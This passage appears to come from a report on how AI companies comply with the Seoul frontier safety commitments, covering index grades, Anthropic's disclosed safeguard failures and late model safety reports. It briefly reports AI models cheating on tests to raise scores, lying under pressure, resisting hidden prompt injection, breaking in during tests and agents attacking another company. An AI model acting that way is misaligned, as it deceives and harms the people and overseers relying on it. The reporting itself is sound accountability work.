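| Meta | Yes | D- | D | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Not graded | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | Yes | D+ | D | F |
| xAI | Yes | C- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | D+ | D | F |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Not graded | Not graded | F |

On the institute's scale, a B means that a company has defined roles and accountability measures with minor gaps. A C means that it has basic mechanisms that are unclear or inconsistently applied, and an F means that it has no credible accountability framework. Three of the four companies with an F are signatories, while Alibaba, which never signed, received a slightly higher grade.

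The July 2025 grades are the hardest to compare with the others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) counted lobbying on AI laws as part of governance in July, but moved it to information sharing in the December edition. This change may partly explain Anthropic's fall from A- to B-, since the reviewers thought well of its record on legislation. The two later editions used the same four governance indicators, but two of the eight reviewers left and one joined between those editions.

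DeepSeek's fall from D to F probably has more to do with the reviewers than with the company. The 2026 evidence on its governance shows little more than that it is an ordinary for-profit company with no public whistleblowing policy. For companies like this, some reviewers found too little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the lack of reported retaliation against staff. An F can therefore mean that a company has a bad record or that it has hardly any public record.

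One of the four indicators is legal structure, and the other three concern whistleblowing, or how safely staff can report wrongdoing. Anthropic and OpenAI stand apart on structure because both are public benefit corporations, which have a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five members with no financial stake in the company, and it can choose and remove a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority. However, a large enough majority of stockholders can change this arrangement. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, has controlled OpenAI's business since October 2025, and the Safety and Security Committee is part of the foundation.

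xAI's record shows why a legal label needs checking. The company became a benefit corporation in 2023 and dropped the status in May 2024, the month it signed the Seoul commitments. It did not announce the change, and it was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation a year later. The news came out in August 2025, between the first two editions in the table, and may explain part of xAI's fall from C- to D. The accountability pledge does not require any particular legal structure, but a company that quietly changes its own legal purpose is a poor example of being open about governance.

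None of the four indicators covers who can stop a dangerous release, which is the core of the accountability pledge. The reviewers considered this under safety frameworks, where they criticised OpenAI's override of its advisers and Google DeepMind's unclear decision-making authority. They also objected that Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment and that xAI's names no decision-making authority.

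Anthropic led the safety frameworks domain with a B-, up from C+ in December 2025, even though it had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in between. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but reviewers also credited the policy for its detailed definitions, Responsible Scaling Officer and outside reviews. Axios presented the index as a sign that voluntary safety had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

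The accountability pledge also requires companies to adhere to paragraphs I to V. The risk assessment domain is useful evidence of whether they do, because it counts tests they have run rather than promised. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Z.ai and Mistral AI, both signatories, received an F because reviewers found little to assess. Either company may have tested its models privately, but the public cannot see that it has kept even the first Seoul promise. None of the nine companies, including the top scorers, ran a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people cause harm, on the flagship model the institute examined.

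### What the index records about Seoul

In its methodology, the institute calls its Seoul indicator a measure of "adherence". The appendix on information sharing records only whether each company signed and, if so, whether it has published a safety framework and how far it has implemented it.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published, substantially implemented | Published, substantially implemented |
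| OpenAI | Published, implementation in progress | Published, implementation in progress |
| Google DeepMind | Published, extent of implementation unclear | Published, implementation in progress |
| Meta | Published, extent of implementation unclear | Published, substantially implemented |
| xAI | Published, substantially implemented | Published, implementation in progress |
| Z.ai | Company reported a published framework; the institute found none | Not published |
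| Mistral AI | Not covered | Not published |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | Not signed | Not signed |

Much of this information comes from the companies themselves. xAI's apparent step backwards coincides with its failure to return the 2026 survey, so it may not have undone any work. Meta's result improved after it answered the survey for the first time since the indicator appeared. Five companies answered in each edition, but not the same five. Cumming (2025) called the participation a "win for transparency" in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's announcement of the December edition. The win is modest because, as the institute acknowledges, it cannot verify what companies tell it.

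The appendix lists Google DeepMind's implementation of its framework as in progress, but Google told the institute that the framework was "fully implemented", at least for the policies and safeguards needed for the risks it had detected. The appendix gives no reason for the difference. The reviewers had both the appendix and Google's answer, but they set their own weights, so outsiders cannot tell whether the discrepancy affected Google's grade.

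Z.ai's entry is more useful because the institute, through its search, caught a claim that a reader of the survey alone would have believed. In July 2025, the institute urged the company to publish the framework it had promised in Seoul. By December, Z.ai claimed to have published one, but in 2026 it conceded that it had no official framework yet.

The indicator does not cover governance roles, resources, public reporting or outside involvement, so a company could have the best possible entry and still be breaking paragraphs VI, VII and VIII.

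### Grades for disclosure

The Seoul indicator is one of ten in the information sharing domain. Anthropic got a B+ for the domain, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B-. Meta got a D+, while xAI, Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D. DeepSeek and Mistral AI each got a D-.

These grades are only a loose guide to the transparency pledge. Some of the other indicators fit the pledge well, such as whether a company publishes a specification of how its models should behave or reports serious incidents. Others have little to do with it, such as the credit companies gain for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing an open letter against building superintelligence. Reviewers also consider companies' stance on AI legislation, so a company that opposed a safety bill could lose marks even if it was completely open about its own practices and had broken no Seoul promise.

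The evidence on whether companies warn governments about dangers is more relevant, since paragraph VII says companies should share more with trusted actors. OpenAI told the institute that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body. Google DeepMind aims to share information with governments if a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, and Meta promises to give authorities summaries of its internal risk assessments "as appropriate". California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, so OpenAI must legally report some incidents even without a policy of its own.

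The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure in much more detail. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score companies out of 100 on what they make public about their main models, covering the data and computing power behind each model, its properties, and its distribution and effects after release. In the third edition, from December 2025, the average score fell from 58 to about 40, close to the 2023 average of 37, according to the Brazilian business publication Exame (*Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*, 2026).

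The researchers added new criteria and assessed some companies for the first time, including xAI, which scored 14, so the fall is not a clean measure of companies becoming more secretive. IBM scored 95, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI came in the middle. Meta and DeepSeek scored low among developers of open models, so letting people download a model does not guarantee that they learn how the company made it. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice tended to score a little higher.

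### The White House pledges

Wang and colleagues' study of the 2023 White House commitments is now mainly of historical interest because its evidence stops at the end of 2024. Its scores for sixteen companies ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple, which never signed the Seoul commitments. The White House pledges included testing models, protecting their weights and marking AI-generated content, but not adopting a safety framework with thresholds.

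OpenAI could score 83% from Wang and colleagues and 33% from SaferAI because the two assessments measured different things. Wang and colleagues assessed whether companies had publicly shown that they were doing what they had promised, while SaferAI assessed how close their frameworks came to good practice in high-risk industries. A company can keep a modest promise in full and still be far from that standard. The White House study is the nearest model for a proper check of the Seoul commitments because it turned each pledge into a list of things to look for. Its results can't replace such a check, since most companies had not yet published a framework when the study's evidence ended.

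### Why the trackers disagree

| Tracker | What it grades | Latest evidence | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues (SaferAI) | Text of safety frameworks | Frameworks from 2025 | Anthropic, 34% |
| Future of Life Institute | Documents, tests, disclosure and some conduct | June 2026 | Anthropic, C+ |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Public information about models | 2025 | IBM, 95 of 100 |
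| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence on the 2023 pledges | End of 2024 | OpenAI, 83% |

In December 2025, IBM led the transparency index with 95 points, while METR still listed it without a framework for severe risks. IBM could tell customers where its training data came from and how it distributes a model without saying what level of danger would make it stop. The Seoul preamble also commits companies to report their models' capabilities and limitations. IBM's score is good evidence that it takes this kind of reporting seriously, but it doesn't make up for the missing framework.

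SaferAI gave Meta a slightly higher overall score than Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, while the AI Safety Index scored Google DeepMind well above Meta, 2.01 to 1.32. Most of the gap in the Index comes from factors other than the companies' framework documents. Google DeepMind did much better on risk assessment and information sharing, and the institute counted 40 technical safety publications from it since 2023, against nine from Meta.

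On safety frameworks alone, Google DeepMind received a C and Meta a C-. Reviewers liked how Google DeepMind tied its thresholds to recognised levels of security, and they thought Meta was weak on chemical and biological risks. Both companies had revised their frameworks after SaferAI's study, so the reviewers were reading newer documents than SaferAI had. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its own ratings in July 2026, so the order in the study may no longer reflect SaferAI's current view.

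Agreement between SaferAI and the index counts for less than it seems to, because the index takes its framework indicators and the underlying evidence from SaferAI. Only the grading is the institute's own. In the July 2025 edition, SaferAI had also carried out the framework analysis. Both lists rank Anthropic's framework first, but this is closer to a second opinion on the same evidence than to a separate finding. The index's governance and risk assessment grades add more because they rest on other evidence.

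Testing models directly avoids this problem because it does not depend on what companies write. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI safety start-up Gray Swan launched with 17 tests of how models behave. Attackers who hid malicious instructions in a text succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, the lowest failure rate on that test. On a test of whether models cheat to get a better score, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8% of cases, one of the highest rates. Such results can show whether safeguards work, which matters for paragraph III, but not who at Google approved either model.

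Outside scrutiny also depends on people continuing to do it. AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's site comparing companies' safety practices, was last updated on 15 September 2025. The institute still uses his list of safety research and has extended it to May 2026.

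## What companies report about their own compliance

Outside trackers can compare documents and test released models, but they usually learn that a company ran a test late or left a safeguard switched off only if the company tells them. The Seoul signatories promised such disclosure in two places. In the transparency pledge, they promised to report publicly on how they implement their commitments, and in the preamble they promised to explain why when their approach changes.

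Anthropic has gone furthest on both pledges. It published a list of departures from its policy in October 2024 and a much longer account of failed safeguards in August 2026. No comparable disclosures from the other nineteen signatories are known, although several have revised their frameworks.

### Four departures in 2024

When Anthropic replaced the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it reviewed how well it had followed the old one. On its page of policy updates, it listed four instances in which it "fell short of meeting the full letter" of the requirements.

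| What Anthropic missed | Its explanation | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit | The extra days produced better tests | It extended the interval to six months |
| It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the policy | The new tasks were a better measure, and the old wording was ambiguous | It removed the ambiguity |
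| Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step | The risk of seriously underestimating the models was low | It began tracking such gaps |
| Tests in one area were not designed to show the required safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale | Its methods could not predict the margin with confidence | It replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement |

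Anthropic judged that all four departures posed minimal risk. That seems right for a test that finished three days late. The third departure is more worrying, because a company that doesn't try hard enough to draw out a model's abilities may conclude that a dangerous model is safe. Anthropic described the departures in an internal report, so outsiders have to rely on its judgment that they were small.

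Anthropic changed the rule in response to three of the four departures, and changed how its staff work only in response to the third. It concluded from the review that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed a better process for tracking compliance. A sceptic could object that a company that writes its own rules can turn any breach into a new rule, though the old three-month testing interval does seem to have been a poor one. Anthropic said in the policy's change log that it had forced teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness.

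By May 2026, Anthropic had posted eight more updates on the page, none of which mentions another departure. The public has few other ways of hearing about one. Under version 3.4 of the policy, staff can report suspected breaches, and the board receives an update every quarter. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board but only "may" tell the public.

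### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic now reports on itself mainly through its Risk Reports, which it promises to publish every three to six months. Each report must cover noteworthy cases where Anthropic departed from the safeguards described in the previous one, and any goals it missed on its Frontier Safety Roadmap. This is probably the closest any signatory comes to the regular reporting the transparency pledge calls for.

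The first of these, Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026, is more than 100 pages long and rates the risk from the company's models as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, though METR expected Anthropic to amend it.

The February report also omitted a problem that Anthropic did not yet know about. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed it in the second Risk Report, published on 14 August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude models from helping someone make a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging. About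 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them.

Anthropic then had a Claude model search everything people had typed on the platforms in that period. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and most of the others came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

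Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk. It also wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The second statement is more useful for judging compliance, because Anthropic's public log had shown no problems for the whole eleven months. Anthropic retroactively changed its February rating from very low to low.

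In the August report, Anthropic also admits that a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. One of these was among Anthropic's most capable models, and it ran without biological filters for the two weeks or so that they could reach it. According to The Next Web, Anthropic closed that route the day it found out. Anthropic also raised its rating for the risk of misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions, from very low to low after its models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests. The AI blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several training failures, including one in which Anthropic trained a production model directly on misaligned behaviour, as well as a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

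Anthropic had a Claude model with access to internal documents and messages review a draft of its report. The model called the section it reviewed candid, but objected that part of the text was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair but published the report without fully addressing them. A company's own model is a weak substitute for an independent reviewer, and this one acknowledged its conflict of interest. The review was still useful because outsiders now know that Anthropic withheld an important incident and can ask about it.

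Since July 2026, Anthropic's policy has required it to disclose each redaction in a Risk Report and to aim to justify it briefly. Under the Seoul commitments, signatories should share the sensitive details they withhold with trusted actors such as their home governments, but they do not have to tell the public that they have withheld anything.

The account of the gap came out in August, four months after the filters were running again. Anthropic updated its policy page on 29 April and 26 May without mentioning the gap. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for disclosure, and four months is within the normal cycle of Risk Reports. That cycle is too slow for outsiders who want to know whether a safeguard is working now.

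### What the other signatories have published

The Next Web noted in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The closest equivalent from another signatory is Z.ai's much smaller admission in 2026 that it did not yet have an official safety framework.

OpenAI has described particular failures, notably its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Such an account can be more detailed than anything in Anthropic's 2024 list, but it covers a single incident, not compliance with a whole framework. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI has not gone through its Preparedness Framework and listed the requirements it missed.

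Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the remaining signatories are not known to have admitted falling short of their commitments. Some may have nothing to admit. Others have no framework, so they could only admit to breaking the Seoul pledge itself.

Companies more often publish lists of what they do well. On a page last updated in July 2026, Anthropic matches its practices to the voluntary commitments it has signed. It links the Seoul commitments to its safety policy, risk assessments, information sharing and public reports, but not to its entry on corporate governance or its whistleblowing policy, although the accountability pledge is about internal governance. The entries describe practices and include no shortfalls. The page does not mention that the filters had been off, even though Anthropic had known about the problem for months.

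### How Anthropic explained its revisions

The preamble's promise to give reasons applies whether a company tightens or loosens its framework. Anthropic has published a reason for nearly every revision.

| Version | Main change | Anthropic's published reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Less frequent full assessments and fewer fixed testing rules | Frequent tests were rushed, and specific methods go out of date |
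| 2.1, March 2025 | No longer promises to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards | Few employees could steal a model, and the main danger is misuse by many users |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the unilateral pause; adds Risk Reports and a roadmap | One company cannot keep the overall risk low by itself |
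| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for automated research and its freedom to pause | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust a say in outside reviews | None in the short entry |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Narrows the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | To "better track the threat model of concern" |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Sends unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | Some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company |

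The reasons vary in quality. Anthropic's reason for version 2.2 is specific enough to dispute, but the timing was awkward because the company narrowed the standard in the same month that it first released models under it.

Anthropic's explanation for version 3.3 is much thinner. The threshold changed from AI that could "significantly help" people who wanted to develop novel weapons to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In August, Anthropic wrote that its models may give significant uplift to such people but do not meet the new threshold. That conclusion would have been much harder to defend under the old wording. The new wording may well be better, but the short entry on the update page doesn't explain what was wrong with the old threshold or whether any model was close to it.

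thezvi expects this to be common. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he thinks the company will change the threshold. He accepts that companies sometimes need to loosen their rules, but argues that the bar should be much higher when a decision about a particular model is pending.

Anthropic's most important revision was to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. In version 2.0, it had reaffirmed its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". In version 3.0, it separated what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued in the policy's introduction that the danger to society depends on all developers. If a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, it reasoned, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to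 do safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic kept two narrower promises to delay. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise covers the case Anthropic was worried about, where a competitor is close behind with weak safeguards. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either promise applies.

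### Revisions at the other leading companies

OpenAI explained the main changes when it published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. One change was that it stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk under the framework and said it would handle persuasion through its other policies. OpenAI announced another rewrite in August 2026. The attack on Hugging Face was an obvious reason, but outsiders can't judge how well the attack explains the changes until OpenAI publishes the new text.

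Google DeepMind removed the names of three internal councils from its framework, and no public reason has come to light. A short explanation would have been enough, such as that the councils had merged or that their names changed too often. Outsiders now know less than before about who at the company accepts a risk.

Meta had replaced its first framework by July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers recorded that Meta had weakened its earlier commitments to pause, but they did not record its reasons, so it is unclear whether Meta kept its promise to explain such changes.

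Between its draft framework of February 2025 and its final framework that August, xAI changed several promises into things it "may" do. As far as is known, it has not explained the softer wording. The draft was the only document xAI had when the Seoul deadline passed, and it served as the company's framework for six months. This weakens the argument xAI could make, reasonable for drafts in general, that a draft is not a commitment and so it had nothing to explain.

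### Whether a weaker pledge breaks the Seoul promise

The argument that Anthropic's version 3.0 breaks the commitments rests on paragraph IV. The signatories promised there that, in the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, and they made no exception for cases where a competitor went ahead. Anthropic's reason for version 3.0 also applied in May 2024, when it signed alongside several competitors it could not control.

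thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes an exchange about this in October 2026. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the loss of the unilateral commitments in a list of complaints about Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of decisions that had cost the company something, such as its strict biological filters and its delay in releasing its Mythos model. These are good evidence of what Anthropic's current leaders are willing to do. They are not a reply to a complaint about what the company has promised, because different leaders, or the same leaders under more pressure, could choose differently.

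The reply to the critics relies on the preamble, where the signatories wrote that their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" may evolve, as long as they give their reasons publicly. On a broad reading, the eight paragraphs are the approaches, so a company can change even its promise to hold back a model if it still pursues the three outcomes. On a narrower reading, a company can change how it carries out the paragraphs but cannot drop any of them.

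The narrower reading is more convincing. If the broad one were right, a signatory could abandon any promise in the document by publishing a paragraph about it, and the words "not to develop or deploy" would seem to serve little purpose. Even on the narrower reading, a company breaks paragraph IV only by going ahead with a model whose risks it can't keep below its threshold, not by changing its framework. Anthropic rates its risks as low, so by its own account it has not done this. But it has published a procedure for going ahead in a case where the Seoul text would require it to stop.

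Giving reasons is a separate duty, and Anthropic has met it better than Google DeepMind or xAI. Its argument about competitors may be wrong, but other people can examine it. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Google and OpenAI had already made some of their promises depend on competitors in 2025, and no leading company has to stop if each waits for the others.

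A company can also pause without having promised to. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Anthropic had dropped the pledge nine months earlier. The pause counts in its favour, but no rule required it, so Anthropic can end it at any time without breaking one.

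### Why admitting a failure can look worse

A company that publishes its failures provides evidence against itself. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) is an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards. Anthropic is listed there because of its own Risk Report, and a company that had the same problem but published nothing would have no entry.

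Politicians can use disclosures in the same way. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about its models' break-ins during tests, US Representative Casar's office called what the company had disclosed "troubling on its own terms". The office noted that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. These criticisms are fair, and honesty shouldn't exempt a company from them. But the letter's details came from Anthropic's answers, and a company that answers vaguely gives its critics much less to use.

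A company with precise rules can have more failures to report than one with vague rules. Anthropic could be three days late with testing in 2024 only because it had set itself a limit of three months. A company that promises to test its models "regularly" has no specific deadline to miss. Making rules more flexible can therefore reduce the number of failures a company has to admit, and one lesson Anthropic drew from its first review was that its rules should be more flexible.

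Suppose two companies each leave a filter off for some of their contractors. The first searches its records, finds the gap and publishes it, while the second never looks. A ranking by known failures would place the second company higher, although it is more dangerous because its filter is still off.

thezvi avoids this mistake by starting from how many failures he would expect. He had assumed that Anthropic had made mistakes at least as bad as the ones it reported, and he had not expected it to report them all, so the August report moderately improved his opinion of the company. He attached a condition, which was that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst. Readers can't check that condition for themselves, and they already know that Anthropic withheld at least one incident that its own reviewer thought it could have described.

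## Releases and incidents that tested the pledges

Outsiders can sometimes check on a company without waiting for it to report on itself. When a company releases a model, anyone can see whether a safety report came with it, and when its models attack someone else, the victim may disclose the attack before the company does. Google, xAI and OpenAI have all faced complaints over such events since March 2025.

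Critics formally accused only Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. The complaints against xAI and OpenAI were based mainly on industry practice, California law and OpenAI's own framework, so applying the Seoul paragraphs to those cases is largely inference.

### Late safety reports

| Model | Public release | First safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | February 2025 | 22 days later |
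| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025, 22 days later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 2025 | None planned |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Dated 20 August 2025, six weeks later |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | Same day |

The signatories promised in the Seoul preamble to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and inappropriate uses, but set no deadline. The 2023 White House commitments were more specific. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) explains that Google and other companies agreed to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art. A missing report is therefore easier to call a breach of the White House pledge than of the Seoul one.

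OpenAI gave a different reason for not publishing a report on GPT-4.1. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, the company argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks. This is a fair use of the Seoul definition, which covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Google and xAI could not easily make the same argument, since each had advertised its new model as ahead of the competition.

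### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model and published nothing about its safety tests. Within days, the company opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

On 2 April, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was experimental. She said Google would publish one when the model went into full production.

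Doshi's argument would be more reasonable if Google had kept the release small. A company might show an unfinished model to a small group, change it in response to their feedback, and document only the final version. Paragraph I requires a risk assessment before a company deploys a model, but the signatories did not define deployment. If an experimental release doesn't count as deployment, a company could offer a model to the public worldwide without having to assess its risks first.

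Google's first model card appeared on 16 April and did not mention outside testing. On 28 April, Google replaced it with a 17-page version. TIME reported that this version described "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. A longer technical report followed in June.

On 29 August, the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63 parliamentarians as signatories, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. The signatories accused Google of releasing the model without the transparency required by paragraph VIII, the pledge on outside involvement, and called this "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public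 can use it, set a timetable for safety reports, and name the testers of each model and the dates of their tests.

In a background document, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI argued that Google had broken the spirit of paragraph I by reporting so late. It also argued that Google had "explicitly" broken paragraph VIII by not saying whether governments took part in testing, even when reporters asked.

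Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis to TIME as testers. However, Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it on 25 March. The institute's findings therefore could not have influenced the decision to release it.

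The claim that Google broke paragraph I is weak. Google says it ran its own tests before the release, and no critic has shown otherwise. Companies must consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so a company can comply with the paragraph without giving a government early access.

The claim about paragraph VIII is stronger. The words "if at all" would have allowed Google to answer in April that no government had tested the model before release, so they are a poor excuse for not answering. Naming the testers would have revealed no dangerous method and probably no commercial secret.

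"Explicitly" is still too strong, because paragraph VIII sets no deadline and does not clearly require a separate explanation for each model. Google could argue that it kept the promise in August, when it gave TIME the names. But anyone deciding in March whether to trust the model did not have that information, and Google supplied it only after months of public criticism.

In July 2025, a parliamentarian asked the UK technology secretary for his assessment of Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, answered that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the AI Security Institute was talking to all major developers. She also welcomed a recent Google framework and the company's plans to publish safety cases. Her answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), gave no assessment of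 Google's compliance, although the institute was part of her department and British officials had been in a position to know more than the public.

Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group was also concerned about other apparent violations and had focused on Google because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. Nolan noted that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first one.

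### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, set the release beside xAI's promise in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and be open about its risk assessments. xAI had not joined the White House commitments, so Seoul was the most relevant promise it had made. The company did not answer her questions about whether a card existed.

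Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, an xAI competitor, called the lack of reporting "reckless". According to Futurism, he also criticised Google and OpenAI, but said they had at least tested their models and written down what they found. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that it was false to say the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. If Hendrycks was right, xAI may have kept paragraph I, but nobody outside the company could tell at that point.

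xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the date 20 August, yet TIME wrote on 29 August that xAI had still not released a safety report. TIME may have missed the card, or xAI may have posted it after the date printed on it. In either case, the public waited at least six weeks.

In its delayed Grok 4 model card, xAI named expert-level biology as the area of highest concern. On one test of solving problems in virology experiments, Grok 4 scored 60% through xAI's service for developers and 71% in its consumer version, while human experts scored 22.1%. xAI responded with filters that block detailed help with biological and chemical weapons, and judged the overall risk of misuse to be low.

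xAI did not give the dates of these tests or say when it had switched on the filters. It reported on the versions "now available" to customers and described some of its safeguards "as of this writing". That is evidence of how Grok 4 worked in August. It leaves open whether the filters were running in July, when the model was already in public use, and paragraph I concerns what a company does before deployment.

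The card also contains little about accountability. xAI mentioned third-party testing of Grok 4's hacking ability but did not name the testers. It did not identify who had approved the release either, although paragraph VII also covers governance.

A week after xAI published its final framework in August 2025, it released Grok Code Fast 1. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the model's card with the framework. The model was dishonest in 71.9% of cases on a test of whether models lie under pressure, above xAI's limit of 50%. xAI explained that the model was for coding and that the company did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant.

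That explanation may be right about the danger, since a coding tool has fewer opportunities to mislead the public. But a company that thinks a limit should not apply to coding models can write the exception into its framework beforehand. xAI's case is the clearest known example of a signatory exceeding a limit it had set for itself. It is relevant to paragraph IV, although the post assesses xAI only against its own framework.

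xAI has since published cards for other models, including xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), in which it tested for dangerous capabilities in line with its current framework. The complaints may have contributed to this, though xAI was also becoming subject to Californian and European law.

Microsoft, another signatory, published a warning about Grok 4, which it sells through its cloud service. According to its *Grok 4* page for customers, Microsoft's own evaluations found the model "less aligned" than the other models it tested and offered there, with a higher risk of harmful content. Microsoft still sold the model, but its customers could read an assessment that xAI had not written.

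### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026 and published its safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the same day. According to the report, this was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold, but it could not rule this out because the model had passed all three of its hacking tests. It therefore applied the safeguards as a precaution.

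The dispute was about which safeguards a High rating requires. Within days, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework calls for special protection against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put this protection in place before the release.

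OpenAI answered that it needed the extra protection only when high hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it had included this reading in the system card because the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Its tests had not shown such autonomy, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

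Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. It also doubted the finding on autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

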